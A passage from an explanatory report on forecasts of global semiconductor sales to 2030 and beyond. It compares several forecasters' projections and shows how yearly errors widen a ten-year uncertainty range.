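| July 2026 | TSMC | 2030 | above 1.5 | High-performance computing is 55% of the market | −4% or more |
| August 2026 | SEMI | 2030 | above 2.0 | AI outweighs slow growth in other electronics | +3% or more |
| September 2026 | Yole Group | 2031 | 2.4 | Higher prices, barely more silicon | +6% |
| October 2026 | McKinsey | 2030 | 2.3 (1.7 to 2.6) | 7% more wafers a year, higher prices | +6% |
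| October 2026 | SEMI's chief executive | 2035 | 2.0 or 3.0 | Growth from AI and quantum computing | +1% or +6% |

None of these central forecasts reaches the 9 percent growth of the simplest projection. Only the top of McKinsey's range reaches it, and McKinsey counts more of the industry than WSTS does. WSTS's forecast for 2027, $2.6 trillion, is higher than every central forecast for 2030 or 2031.

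If WSTS is right about 2027, these forecasts imply that sales will fall later in the decade. Some of the forecasters expect memory prices to ease. But most of them published before WSTS's December estimate, and forecasters have repeatedly had to raise their forecasts in 2026 to catch up with sales, so their next ones may be higher. Their agreement around $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion is weak evidence, because they see the same sales data and read each other's work.

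### How yearly errors widen a ten-year range

A mistake in one year changes the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, with a typical size s each year, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of years. A 90 percent range is then the central projection multiplied and divided by

e^(1.645 × s × √n)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Past one-year forecasts of chip sales missed by 11 percent at the median and 19 percent on average, so a reasonable s lies between 10 and 20 percent. The table uses the central projection of 9 percent growth from 2026.

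| Typical error each year | Range for 2031, $ trillion | Range for 2036, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 to 4.0 | 2.5 to 7.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 to 4.8 | 2.0 to 9.3 |
| 20% | 1.3 to 5.8 | 1.5 to 12.1 |

With a 15 percent yearly error, the top of the 2036 range is almost five times the bottom. The high case of $11.2 trillion falls inside the range only if yearly errors are about 20 percent, and even then the cap on world output is a good reason to doubt that figure.

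Real errors aren't independent, and the dependence can make the range narrower or wider than the formula gives. Booms in memory tend to end in slumps, which would pull sales back towards the old trend and narrow the range. A wrong growth rate would widen it, because it adds to the error in the same direction every year. Even with no unusual years, sales in 2036 would be $2.7 trillion if true growth were 4 percent instead of 9 percent, and $6.7 trillion if it were 14 percent.

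The range should also be skewed downwards, because the central projection starts from a year of extreme memory prices. An analyst who expected memory sales to halve would center the 2036 range on $3.1 trillion instead of $4.3 trillion, and with a 15 percent yearly error that range would run from $1.4 trillion to $6.7 trillion. Both software cases for 2036, $3.8 trillion and $5.9 trillion, fall inside both this range and the one centered on $4.3 trillion, so a ten-year projection can't show which industry will be larger.
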